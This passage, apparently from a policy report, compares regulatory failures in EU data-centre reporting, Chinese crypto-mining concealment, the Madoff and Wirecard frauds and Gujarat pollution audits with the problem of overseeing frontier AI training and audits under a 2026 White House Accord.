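About 770 facilities reported in the first round, some 36% of those the Commission's researchers thought eligible, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. No facilities reported in Czechia, and roughly one in six did in Ireland, where data centres are a major political issue. The eligible total of just over 2,000 is an estimate, so the true rate could differ, but the estimate would have to be much too high for compliance to look good.

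Confidentiality doesn't fully explain the gap, because operators could keep trade secrets from the public but had to give the figures to the authorities. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a fossil-free internet, wrote in *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for companies that hadn't reported. The mandatory European form, with no known penalties, did about as well as the first Texan survey.

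Some of the failure lay with governments. In some countries, national authorities collect the reports and pass them to the Commission. The Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* describes Ireland's difficulty in setting up a system to do this. This looks like a lack of capacity, though critics of the Irish government blamed its light touch towards the industry. Confusion about a new form is also likely to be greatest in its first year.

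The reports that did arrive contained obvious errors. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which worked on the Commission's analysis, said some operators had reported more electricity for their computers than for the entire building, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. He wants the system to flag impossible entries as operators type them in. Such a check would catch careless mistakes but miss false figures that were plausible.

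He also identified a problem that matters more for AI. Many data centres are colocation sites, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling and the tenants run their own servers. The landlord knows how much electricity and water the site uses but often lacks data on the tenants' computing. AI developers rent much of their capacity, so a register based only on information from building operators could list every site and still omit the company training the model.

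To make the register more useful, the Commission proposed public labels in September 2026 that would grade data centres on energy and water efficiency, using figures that operators already report, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). Efficient operators would then have a reason to report. But the labels would not show what the servers do, so the AI Office would need other records to find a training run.

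### When local officials hide the load

American and European officials struggled to get information from companies, but in Fuzhou, a city in China's Jiangxi province, local officials helped to conceal it. Xiao Yi, the city's Communist Party secretary and therefore its most powerful official, backed a company that mined cryptocurrency. Officials altered statistics and reclassified the company's electricity use to disguise the mining.

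The concealment became public after the party's anti-corruption investigators opened a case against Xiao in 2021. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The bribery makes his case an imperfect guide to governments that protect a company because they believe it is good for the economy. But the method of concealment didn't depend on his motive. Xiao had authority over the officials who compiled the records and wanted the company to succeed, so his superiors could not rely on the records.

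Air pollution in China provides better evidence on this problem. The central government judged local officials partly on air quality while relying on pollution readings that were handled locally. It later introduced automated monitors that sent their readings to it directly. Cities automated on different dates, and in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), the economist Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared reported pollution immediately before and after each city's switch. The real air was unlikely to become much dirtier on that particular day, but reported particulate pollution rose sharply, which suggests that the earlier readings had been too low.

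The jump could be partly due to a change of instruments, and the study is about pollution, which is harder to measure than electricity. But it compares the same places under two reporting systems, whereas Fuzhou is a single scandal that investigators happened to uncover.

People who compile records locally may be punished or rewarded for the numbers they send to the centre, and they can write down different ones. If a meter transmits readings directly to the centre, they would have to tamper with the equipment or its surroundings, which is riskier and may leave evidence. The centre can also compare one site's readings with those from thousands of others to look for odd patterns.

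A direct meter in Fuzhou would have shown how much electricity the company used but not whether it was mining, and part of the deception was about what the electricity was for. Central officials could still have noticed that a customer in an ordinary category was drawing a great deal of power day and night, and asked why. Similarly, a national AI office that received readings straight from utilities wouldn't have to accept a mayor's account of a local project's power use. However, detecting training from those readings would require much faster meters than utilities normally install.

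### What remained after China's ban

The American share of Bitcoin mining rose from 3.4% in January 2020 to 37.8% in January 2022, according to the Cambridge figures that the EIA used. The agency attributes the recent growth mainly to miners relocating from China, which cracked down on mining nationwide in 2021.

The EIA cites a December 2021 report of an underground mining industry still operating in China after the ban. This is decent evidence that some mining survived, but it doesn't establish how much. The ban also made mining harder to measure, because miners who had once told utilities or researchers what they were doing now had a reason to lie.

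An AI regulator would face a milder version of this problem if it restricted large runs. A prohibition gives a company a strong reason to hide its runs, which a duty to report mostly does not.

### Where mines and AI training differ

Mines are easier to move than AI data centres. Miners often stack their machines in containers and take them wherever power is cheap. A frontier cluster needs fast connections between its chips, heavy cooling and usually its own substation, so a developer can't quickly move it to avoid an inspection. But the developer may be able to move a training run to another site that it already rents, and a regulator watching only one building would then miss it.

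Mines are also more numerous than frontier AI developers. They range from a single workstation to sites with 100,000 machines, and the EIA knew of 137 facilities but had no confidence that it had found them all. Only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs, so a regulator with a few good analysts could know each one well, which was never realistic for mining.

Interruptions cost a miner very little, since a mine that shuts down for an hour loses only about an hour's income. ERCOT used this in a scheme in which large customers cut their consumption when the grid was under strain. The scheme enlisted up to 1,530 MW, much of it from miners, and required participants to tell the state how much power they expected to need over the next five years. An AI developer can also save a training run and resume it later, but tens of thousands of expensive chips stand idle in the meantime.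 The developer is therefore less able to switch everything off during an inspection, and less likely to volunteer forecasts in exchange for a payment from the grid.

All of this should make AI sites easier to find than mines, but working out what they are doing is harder. Mining machines are built for one task, so an official who finds 100 MW of them knows what the electricity is for, whereas AI chips can switch between training a model and serving customers within the same day.

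Bitcoin also has a public ledger, from which anyone can estimate how much computation the whole network is performing. The Cambridge researchers could therefore put bounds on the world's mining without any replies from miners, and the EIA could compare its list of sites with an independent total. AI developers produce no such ledger. A regulator that added up every training run companies had reported would have no outside total from which to work out how many were missing.

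## Two financial regulators that had the powers: Madoff and Wirecard

Finance has something close to Bitcoin's ledger, because clearing houses, depositories and banks keep their own records of trades and balances. A regulator that doubts a firm's claims can often check them with one of these institutions. In two famous frauds, nobody completed that check in time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) missed Bernard Madoff's fraud for sixteen years. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, did not report the payments company Wirecard to prosecutors until an auditor told it about falsified bank confirmations. Official inquiries later questioned both regulators about these failures, so the evidence on causes is much better than for any of the AI cases.

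### Six complaints in sixteen years

Madoff ran a well-known stockbroking business in New York and also invested money for clients. The investment business was a Ponzi scheme, meaning he paid earlier investors with money from later ones. He confessed in December 2008, and senators put the amount stolen at $50 billion. The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, then investigated his own agency. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people.

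Kotz summarised the results for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). Between June 1992 and December 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff, or eight counting all three versions of one complaint. It also knew of two 2001 articles that questioned his unusually steady returns. The SEC responded to the complaints with three examinations, in which inspectors go through a firm's records, and two enforcement investigations. None seriously tested whether Madoff was trading at all.

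Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, submitted three versions of his complaint about Madoff, in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the last, he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

The SEC came across another warning by accident in April 2004, when its examiners found internal emails at a firm that had money with Madoff. The firm's employees had used public information to check his claim that he traded huge volumes of options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price. They reasoned that he couldn't have traded them on an exchange, because the exchange didn't handle enough of them. In a private deal, somebody would have had to take the other side, and they found it inconceivable that he could find anyone to do so on that scale. They concluded that he had to be misrepresenting his options trading. An examiner could have tested this argument against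 records that Madoff didn't control.

### The check that nobody finished

The consultants who helped Kotz considered independently confirming trades the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme. SEC staff came close to doing this several times. The records they needed were at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of securities holdings, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), then the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

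| Inquiry | Attempted check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | DTC records | Examiners got them from Madoff instead of DTC |
| 2004 examination, Washington | Letter asking the NASD for trading data | Staff drafted it but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
| 2005 examination, New York | Request to an institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | It reported no activity in his account for the period, and an assistant director didn't follow up |
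| 2006 investigation | Question to the NASD about his options on a certain date | The NASD reported none, and staff took no further steps |
| 2006 investigation | Letter to his supposed trading partners in Europe | Staff drafted it but decided not to send it |

Investigators had another chance to catch Madoff in May 2006, when he testified that he cleared his trades through DTC and gave them his account number. Insurance Journal (2009) reports that he later said he had thought it was "game over" and was "astonished" that the SEC didn't follow up.

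At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on his findings, published as *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify* (2010), Kotz agreed with the chairman that a single phone call or letter would have exposed the fraud. SEC staff had worried about receiving too much data, but they would have received conspicuously little, because Madoff wasn't making the trades he reported to clients. His clients' statements might show $2 billion in options on a day with no independent record of them. Kotz's team compared client statements with DTC records for the day of Madoff's testimony and saw the mismatch immediately.

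The claim about a single phone call is probably too strong. In the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), the consultants more cautiously thought that comparing trading volumes would have revealed a serious warning sign, and that further inquiry would then probably have uncovered the scheme or at least the fictitious trades. The SEC had already received two answers that should have alarmed it, in the 2005 examination and the 2006 investigation. Third-party records help only if the person who receives them understands what they imply and has time to pursue it.

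### Inexperienced staff and impatient supervisors

A staff attorney who had recently graduated from law school led most of the work on the 2006 investigation. She had joined the SEC only 19 months before receiving the case, according to a passage of the SEC inspector general's report quoted by Benefits Canada. The inspector general also found that both earlier examination teams lacked the expertise to spot signs of fraud and didn't understand how Madoff's firm executed, cleared and settled its supposed trades. One team believed it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that sent him their clients' money.

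The examiners concentrated on front-running, a kind of misconduct they understood better, in which a broker trades ahead of customers' orders to profit from the resulting price change. The investigators spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. When he claimed to trade in Europe, they could have asked the SEC's own Office of International Affairs about it, but they didn't.

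Kotz told the Senate Banking Committee that the SEC put too much emphasis on how many examinations it completed in a year. Examiners at Madoff's firm wanted to continue, but their supervisor told them that time was up. The Washington and New York offices also had nearly identical examinations open at once, and neither knew until Madoff told one team that he had already given the documents to the other.

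Some people at the SEC understood the warnings. Its Boston office was impressed by Markopolos's complaint and wanted an investigation, but it sent the case to New York because Madoff was there and because SEC offices had a reputation for hoarding cases. The head of the Boston office emailed his New York counterpart, and Boston followed up a few weeks later to make sure someone was working on it. Kotz thought that if Boston had kept the case, it would probably have uncovered the fraud.

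The New York investigators had the legal power to act and a detailed analysis from Markopolos, but they apparently couldn't tell that the analysis was good. Their inaction looks like unwillingness, but it may have come from a lack of expertise. A regulator needs some expertise of its own to use analysis from outsiders, even when they offer it for free. This matters for AI because a small agency might hope to rely on outside researchers to spot large training runs.

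### What Madoff's reputation did

Madoff had served on SEC advisory committees. On a call, a senior examiner in the SEC's Washington office reminded junior examiners in New York that Madoff was "a very well-connected, powerful person". One of them took this as a warning about pushing him too hard without substantial evidence, according to HuffPost's *Madoff Claimed He Was "On The Short List" To Be Next SEC*.

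Madoff encouraged this impression. He sat with junior examiners for hours, dropped the names of senior officials, and said he was on the short list to become the next SEC chairman. Compliance Week points out that nothing in the inspector general's report supports that claim. When examiners asked for information he didn't want to provide, he became aggressive, and their superiors didn't back them up enough.

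Markopolos had no such standing with the investigators. They discounted his complaint because he wasn't an insider and because he mentioned a bounty, which made them think he only wanted money. Their reasoning was poor, because he might have received a bounty for exposing front-running but not a Ponzi scheme. If he had only wanted money, he would have argued that Madoff was front-running, but he had called that the unlikely explanation.

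### Deference without improper influence

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that anyone who worked on these cases had a financial or other inappropriate connection to Madoff that influenced the work, or that senior officials had interfered. One former SEC assistant director, Eric Swanson, had a relationship with Madoff's niece and later married her, but Kotz's office found no sign that this affected the examinations. The search was imperfect because the SEC's email archive had substantial gaps, only some of which contractors restored, but it was still far more thorough than anything outsiders have been able to do at an AI agency.

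This finding counts strongly against the capture explanation, at least by Carpenter and Moss's stricter test, which requires intent by the industry. The financial industry had little reason to protect a man who was stealing its clients' money, and two of the six warnings came from a hedge fund manager and another firm's staff. Madoff did influence the SEC, but he did it by lying to its examiners.

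Senator Charles Grassley had a different explanation, calling the failure evidence of a "culture of deference toward the Wall Street elite", according to The Washington Times (2009). The evidence about Madoff's reputation supports him. But honest officials can defer to a famous man without expecting anything in return, and the usual protections against capture, such as ethics rules and limits on taking jobs in the industry, do little to prevent this. The SEC also relied on Madoff for its facts, as AI regulators rely on developers, although the SEC could have written to better sources.

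The inspections even helped the fraud, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his business, and Kotz found that this reassured some of them. Those investors would probably have been better off with no examination than with one that was bound to miss the fraud.

The SEC's examinations office accepted all 37 of the consultants' recommendations. These included requiring examiners to verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party, giving them direct access to trading databases, and requiring the office to assess tips within 30 days. Mandatory checks are a good remedy for deference, because a junior examiner no longer has to decide whether to offend someone powerful by asking for one. Senator Richard Shelby doubted that more money alone would solve the problem, since the report described an agency that didn't know how to use the information it already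 had.

### Wirecard and the short sellers

On 22 June 2020 Wirecard, a member of Germany's main share index, announced that €1.9 billion was missing. It had claimed that third parties were holding the money for it in escrow accounts. The company filed for insolvency within days of the announcement. At the European Commission's request, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which promotes consistent supervision across the EU, examined how Germany had overseen Wirecard's financial reporting and published its findings in *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020).

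By then the Financial Times had been publishing detailed allegations about Wirecard for well over a year. After the newspaper's reports of early 2019, BaFin acted first against short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. On 18 February 2019 it banned short selling of Wirecard shares, a decision that its executive director Elisabeth Roegele had worked on for four days, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2021). Short sellers can profit by exposing a fraud or by spreading false rumours, and BaFin presumably feared the latter.

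BaFin also filed a criminal complaint against Financial Times journalists and asked for an examination of Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investor group, described the complaint as BaFin suing the newspaper, and overstated the case by calling it the regulator's only apparent reaction to the reporting. But the examination moved slowly. The press had questioned in early 2019 whether the revenue from Wirecard's partner companies was real, and BaFin didn't widen the examination to cover that business until October.

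### A company that nobody supervised as a whole

BaFin's narrow view of its role started with Wirecard's corporate structure. Germany's finance ministry explained that Wirecard's parent company didn't count as a financial holding company, so BaFin's banking supervision covered only its subsidiary, Wirecard Bank. The ministry said that large payment companies should generally be subject to financial supervision, but that this would require a change in EU law.

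The parent's accounts fell under a separate system with two tiers. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, examined listed companies' accounts first. BaFin could step in when the panel had finished, or earlier if it had substantial doubts about the panel's work. Several other bodies also had part of the evidence or part of the power to use it:

| Body | What it could contribute | What held it back |
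|---|---|---|
| Accounting panel | Examining the parent's accounts | No power to conduct a forensic investigation |
| BaFin's accounting team | Requesting an examination or taking one over | Too little information from the panel |
| Other BaFin teams | Press reports, complaints and signs of market abuse | They didn't always pass these on to the accounting team |
| Audit Oversight Body | Knowing whether the auditor had broken the rules | Confidentiality law kept it from telling BaFin or the panel |
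| Public prosecutor | A full forensic investigation | Needed the panel or BaFin to report a suspicion |

The panel had examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts in 2015 and 2016 and found no error. ESMA thought the panel should have been more sceptical, especially after allegations emerged during the examination. The panel then didn't examine the accounts for any of the next three years, despite warnings in the international press, and BaFin didn't ask it to.

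BaFin and the panel had a legal duty to report suspected crimes to prosecutors, but they believed the law required strong evidence first. To get that evidence, they might have needed forensic powers that only the prosecutor had. BaFin did not notify the prosecutor until 18 June 2020, after Wirecard's auditor, EY, told BaFin that someone had falsified the confirmations of the €1.9 billion.

BaFin's power to take over from the panel was also hard to use. BaFin could take over if it had substantial doubts about an examination, but the panel's answers were too vague to show what the panel was doing. Of the 71 second-tier examinations BaFin carried out between 2010 and 2019, only five resulted from such doubts.

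Dividing the evidence can prevent detection even if every official is competent. Suppose, for illustration, that one listed company in a hundred is a serious fraud, and that three bodies each have one warning sign. Each sign is five times as likely at a fraudulent company as at an honest one. A body that sees only its own sign should put the odds of fraud at 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. Someone who saw all three would calculate odds of

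(1 ÷ 99) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ÷ 99,

a probability of about 56%. No official would call in a prosecutor over a 5% chance, but 56% clearly warrants an investigation. The calculation exaggerates the benefit of sharing if the signs have a common source, for example if all three bodies have read the same newspaper article.

Something similar can happen inside one agency. At BaFin, the accounting team was unaware of some relevant press articles, even when Wirecard's share price fell sharply after they were published. Another team knew of a complaint that should have raised concerns about the accounts, but thought it was relevant only to other teams. In Madoff's case, Kotz told senators that nobody at the SEC had added up the complaints.

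### BaFin's defence

BaFin defended itself mostly by pointing to the limits of its powers. It supervised the bank but not the group, and the law required the panel to examine the accounts first. BaFin played no part while the panel was working, and it said that neither body could order a forensic investigation into fraud by top management.

ESMA accepted some of this. It thought BaFin and the panel might lack the powers to turn a suspicion into something they could report, though it didn't check whether their strict reading of German law was correct. It also didn't expect accounting supervisors to search for fraud where nothing suggested it, and its reviewers tried not to let hindsight make warnings look more obvious than they were at the time.

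The defence is much less convincing for 2016 to 2018, when BaFin could have asked the panel to examine Wirecard and didn't. BaFin had relied on the panel to read the press, and ESMA recommended that it make its own assessment in future. It also had enough authority over the parent company's shares to ban short selling after four days' work. The accounting examination was widened about eight months after the ban.

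### National pride, divided powers or too few staff

ESMA rejected understaffing as an explanation. It found that both BaFin and the panel had adequate resources and highly skilled people, and had assigned enough of them to Wirecard. There were some signs of strain at the panel, which ESMA advised to prioritise urgent examinations and to reconsider the four-year contracts that could disrupt them. But ESMA judged staffing against what each body had to do under the two-tier system, and a team large enough for a limited review of accounts can still be much too small to uncover a fraud.

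Members of the German parliament, the Bundestag, gave more political explanations. The Bundestag (2020) had asked a committee of inquiry to establish, among other things, whether BaFin should or could have recognised wrongdoing earlier. BloombergQuint's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* reports that, after hearing about 100 witnesses, lawmakers blamed "collective supervisory failures", hostility towards foreign critics, political cronyism and a "longing for a digital national champion". The opposition had an interest in embarrassing the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, who was then running for chancellor.

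Scholz's ministry did have a way to influence BaFin. The Bundestag's *Endgültiges Protokoll (Bandabschrift) 19/39* (2021) records an official telling the inquiry that the ministry didn't supervise markets itself but oversaw BaFin's legal and technical decisions. BaFin reported to the ministry often and in detail about Wirecard, sometimes before acting. ESMA called this inappropriate because it gave the ministry a chance to object, but saw no concrete evidence that the ministry had changed any decision. Some members of BaFin's market-abuse team had also traded Wirecard securities, which gave them a possible personal reason for bias, unrelated to national pride.

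The short-selling ban and the complaint against journalists are the best evidence for the political explanation, because divided powers can't explain them. BaFin took both steps itself, without waiting for the panel, and both targeted critics of a celebrated German company. BaFin may have wanted to protect a national champion. Or it may have believed that speculators were manipulating the shares, although pride in the company might have made that easier to believe.

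ESMA's review couldn't settle this because it covered the supervision of accounts, not short selling or market abuse. Giegold (2020), in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin*, criticised the framework for such reviews as narrow. Landgraf, in *Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus*, found that the inquiry's final report, published in June 2021, also left important questions open, and saw the relationship between BaFin and the Munich prosecutors as central to the mystery.

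Divided powers are the better-documented cause of the slow examination. National pride could plausibly explain why BaFin was quicker to suspect Wirecard's critics than to suspect the company. The two can reinforce each other, because an official who admires a company will more easily assume that another agency has already checked it.

### The reforms of 2021

In April 2021 a government witness told the inquiry that German laws, rules and institutions had been unable to prevent the fraud. According to the Bundestag's *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/42* (2021), the cabinet had approved a bill to strengthen the integrity of financial markets, and the government was changing how BaFin worked and who worked there. The resulting law ended the panel's role and made BaFin solely responsible for examining listed companies' accounts from 2022.

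This removed the worst hand-over in the old system, since BaFin no longer has to judge an examination it can't see. But it couldn't by itself make BaFin's teams share complaints and press reports. The SEC was a single agency with wide powers throughout the Madoff years, and its offices still failed to coordinate.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI regulators could also get records from third parties, such as chip sellers and cloud providers. In the 1992 examination, SEC staff wanted the depository's records but accepted copies from Madoff, much as the mayor of Memphis accepted xAI's count of its own running turbines. A regulator that wants to know how many chip-hours a developer used should ask the cloud provider directly rather than accept the developer's copy of the records.

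Outsiders also gave the first warnings in several of the AI cases. Environmental lawyers counted xAI's turbines, and independent security researchers disclosed an incident that OpenAI hadn't reported to the European AI Office. A regulator that dismissed such people, as the SEC dismissed Markopolos, would lose one of its best sources. It might be especially tempted to dismiss critics of a national champion, such as France's Mistral.

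Oversight of AI training in the United States is similarly divided. One body has the power to demand developers' records, another has the expertise to interpret them, and another handles building permits. If the Energy Information Administration goes ahead with its data centre survey, confidentiality rules will probably restrict what it can share, much as they did for Germany's Audit Oversight Body.

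The comparison is weaker on concealment. Wirecard's missing money existed only in documents, and Madoff fabricated trades on paper, but training a frontier model requires real chips in a large, visible building. This makes it easier for an AI regulator to find the building, but helps less with learning what runs inside.

Madoff and Wirecard claimed activity or money that didn't exist, so a regulator could pick one claim and ask a third party to confirm it. A developer with an undeclared training run would be leaving out something real, so there would be no claim to check. The SEC's remedy of verifying a sample of transactions wouldn't work well for finding such a run. A regulator would need nearly complete records of who had access to large numbers of chips, and would then have to look for computing that no developer had explained.

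Frauds like Madoff's also tend to come to light eventually, because investors ask for their money back and it isn't there. An undeclared training run has no similar event to reveal it, so a regulator that missed it may never learn that there was anything to investigate, even after the company has its model.

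## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiments and AI audits

The warning about falsified bank confirmations that finally led BaFin to go to the prosecutor came from EY, Wirecard's own auditor. Companies nearly everywhere choose and pay the firms that check them, and AI developers mostly do the same. An outside auditor could in principle supply the skills a small regulator lacks. The best evidence on whether this works comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where four economists changed the rules for auditing factory pollution and compared the results with the old system.

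### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996, in response to a belief that inspections had failed to enforce pollution standards, the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the board.

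Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly, though the scheme's other rules looked strict on paper. Each audit team needed members with degrees in relevant sciences, had to renew its certificate every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports and close a plant that filed none.

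*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements and making up the numbers. The board thought the reports were so unreliable that it hardly reviewed them. The industry then went to court, unsuccessfully, to have the audits abolished because the board was ignoring them.

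### Four changes to the auditor's incentives

The economists worked with the board on a reform covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
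- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

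The bonus scheme left the average fee unchanged:

0.5 × 52,500 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.25 × 35,000 = 45,000 rupees.

Each part would probably do little without the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some re-measurement. Without re-measurement, auditors would keep inventing numbers even if they were paid more.

### What the auditors reported

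Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-measure a sample of the plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

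The colleges' readings did not show the same clustering below the limit. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or if the industry had captured the board and persuaded it to set a limit that plants could narrowly meet, so neither explains the auditors' readings.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or 81%. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one, the study's figures imply the following:

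| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit when re-measured | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit in the audit reports | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of breaches that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The board would have learned of about a third of the breaches under the old rules and most of them under the new ones. But false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, when only 14% belonged there.

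Nine audit firms in the first year, and fifteen in the second, worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms also reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The same firms reported differently depending on who chose them, who paid them and whether anybody would check, which suggests that an AI auditor's professional reputation would not be enough on its own.

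### Why some plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

The size of the average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts and many of them presumably stayed over the limit.

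The board's penalties explain this pattern fairly well. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found one at more than ten times the limit. Moderate polluters, unlike the worst ones, therefore had little to fear from an honest audit.

The Gujarat auditors provided information to a regulator that lacked it but was willing to punish. In the year before the study, the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one in ten sampled plants. The experiment gives no reason to think that better audits would change anything where the authorities don't want to act on them. In Southaven, for example, Mississippi's regulators already knew about xAI's turbines and had decided the company didn't need a permit.

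The researchers also can't separate the effects of three of the changes, because they introduced them together. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but it began for every plant in the reformed group at once. The study lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors in a longer trial. The reform seems to have been worth its cost of roughly $1,300 per plant, with benefits of roughly $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues call these estimates tentative.

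### Doubling the number of inspections

A regulator could instead send more of its own inspectors. The same four economists also tested this in Gujarat, working with the board to double the inspection rate for a group of plants, on condition that the extra visits were assigned at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly.

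The economists attribute this to poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected most. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Random visits mostly went to plants that were less likely to be serious offenders.

The economists fitted a model of the board's behaviour to the experimental data to estimate how much the choice of targets mattered. In their simulations, inspections that the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate depends on the model, so it is less certain than the experimental finding that extra random visits did little.

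Random assignment worked well for choosing auditors because it stopped plants from picking lenient ones. It worked badly for choosing which plants to inspect because it ignored what the inspectors already knew, although in Gujarat they didn't know much. The 2018 study found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, an article in Microeconomic Insights, adds that the board had limited tools for using what it learned.

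An AI regulator should therefore learn more by asking a few well-chosen companies about their computing than by visiting data centres at random. Chip sales, electricity records and tips from employees could help it choose the companies. But letting officials choose works only if they want to find the worst offenders, as the Gujarat board evidently did. A government protecting a national champion could send its inspectors elsewhere, and BaFin used its discretion to pursue Wirecard's critics first. Choosing a small share of inspections at random would reduce efficiency somewhat but make it harder to exempt one company for years.

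### The White House Accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. The company should also "partner with" an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the auditors' reports and make sure it fixes any problems.

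The Accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for what they should test.

| | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks the work | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | A random draw | A central fund | Engineering colleges | The plant and the regulator |
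| White House Accord | The company | Presumably the company | Nobody specified | A committee of the company's board |

The Accord is weaker in one respect than the Gujarat system that failed. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors sent their reports to the regulator, which could have read them more carefully. An AI company's auditor will report to the company's directors, and the Accord doesn't require anyone to tell the government what the auditor found.

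There is still a reasonable case for audits. National Law Review points out that developers have technical knowledge that outsiders may lack, and that detailed rules could quickly become obsolete. An auditor can adapt its tests to a new model faster than an agency can rewrite a regulation. A board committee that takes the job seriously can also order changes without waiting for a court. An independent check, if it is real, is better than leaving managers to judge their own controls.

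Little of the Accord had visibly been put into practice by early November. On 6 November, Avani Desai, the CEO of Schellman, wrote that the deal had a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the AI auditors (Desai, 2026). Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements, but the Gujarat results suggest that she is asking the right question.

The government may still add to the Accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Super Intelligence Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

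### Embedded evaluators and state laws

Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company. This could fix a weakness that the Gujarat reform did not address. Auditors there arranged their visits in advance under both sets of rules, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls just for the day. A company would find it much harder to prepare for an evaluator who is in the building every week, and that evaluator might hear about a large training run from the people working on it.

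The arrangement may also make evaluators less impartial. Some auditing researchers believe that people deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat results are only somewhat reassuring. The same auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant and didn't choose their clients, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers for months. Much will depend on whether the company can remove an evaluator and whether the evaluator may speak to the government. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of activity.

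Some states have tried to put auditing into law, including Illinois, whose SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. This will make it harder for a company to avoid an audit, but Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and the High Court's order did not make them accurate. If the developer picks and pays the auditor, a legal duty to be audited could produce many reassuring but unreliable reports.

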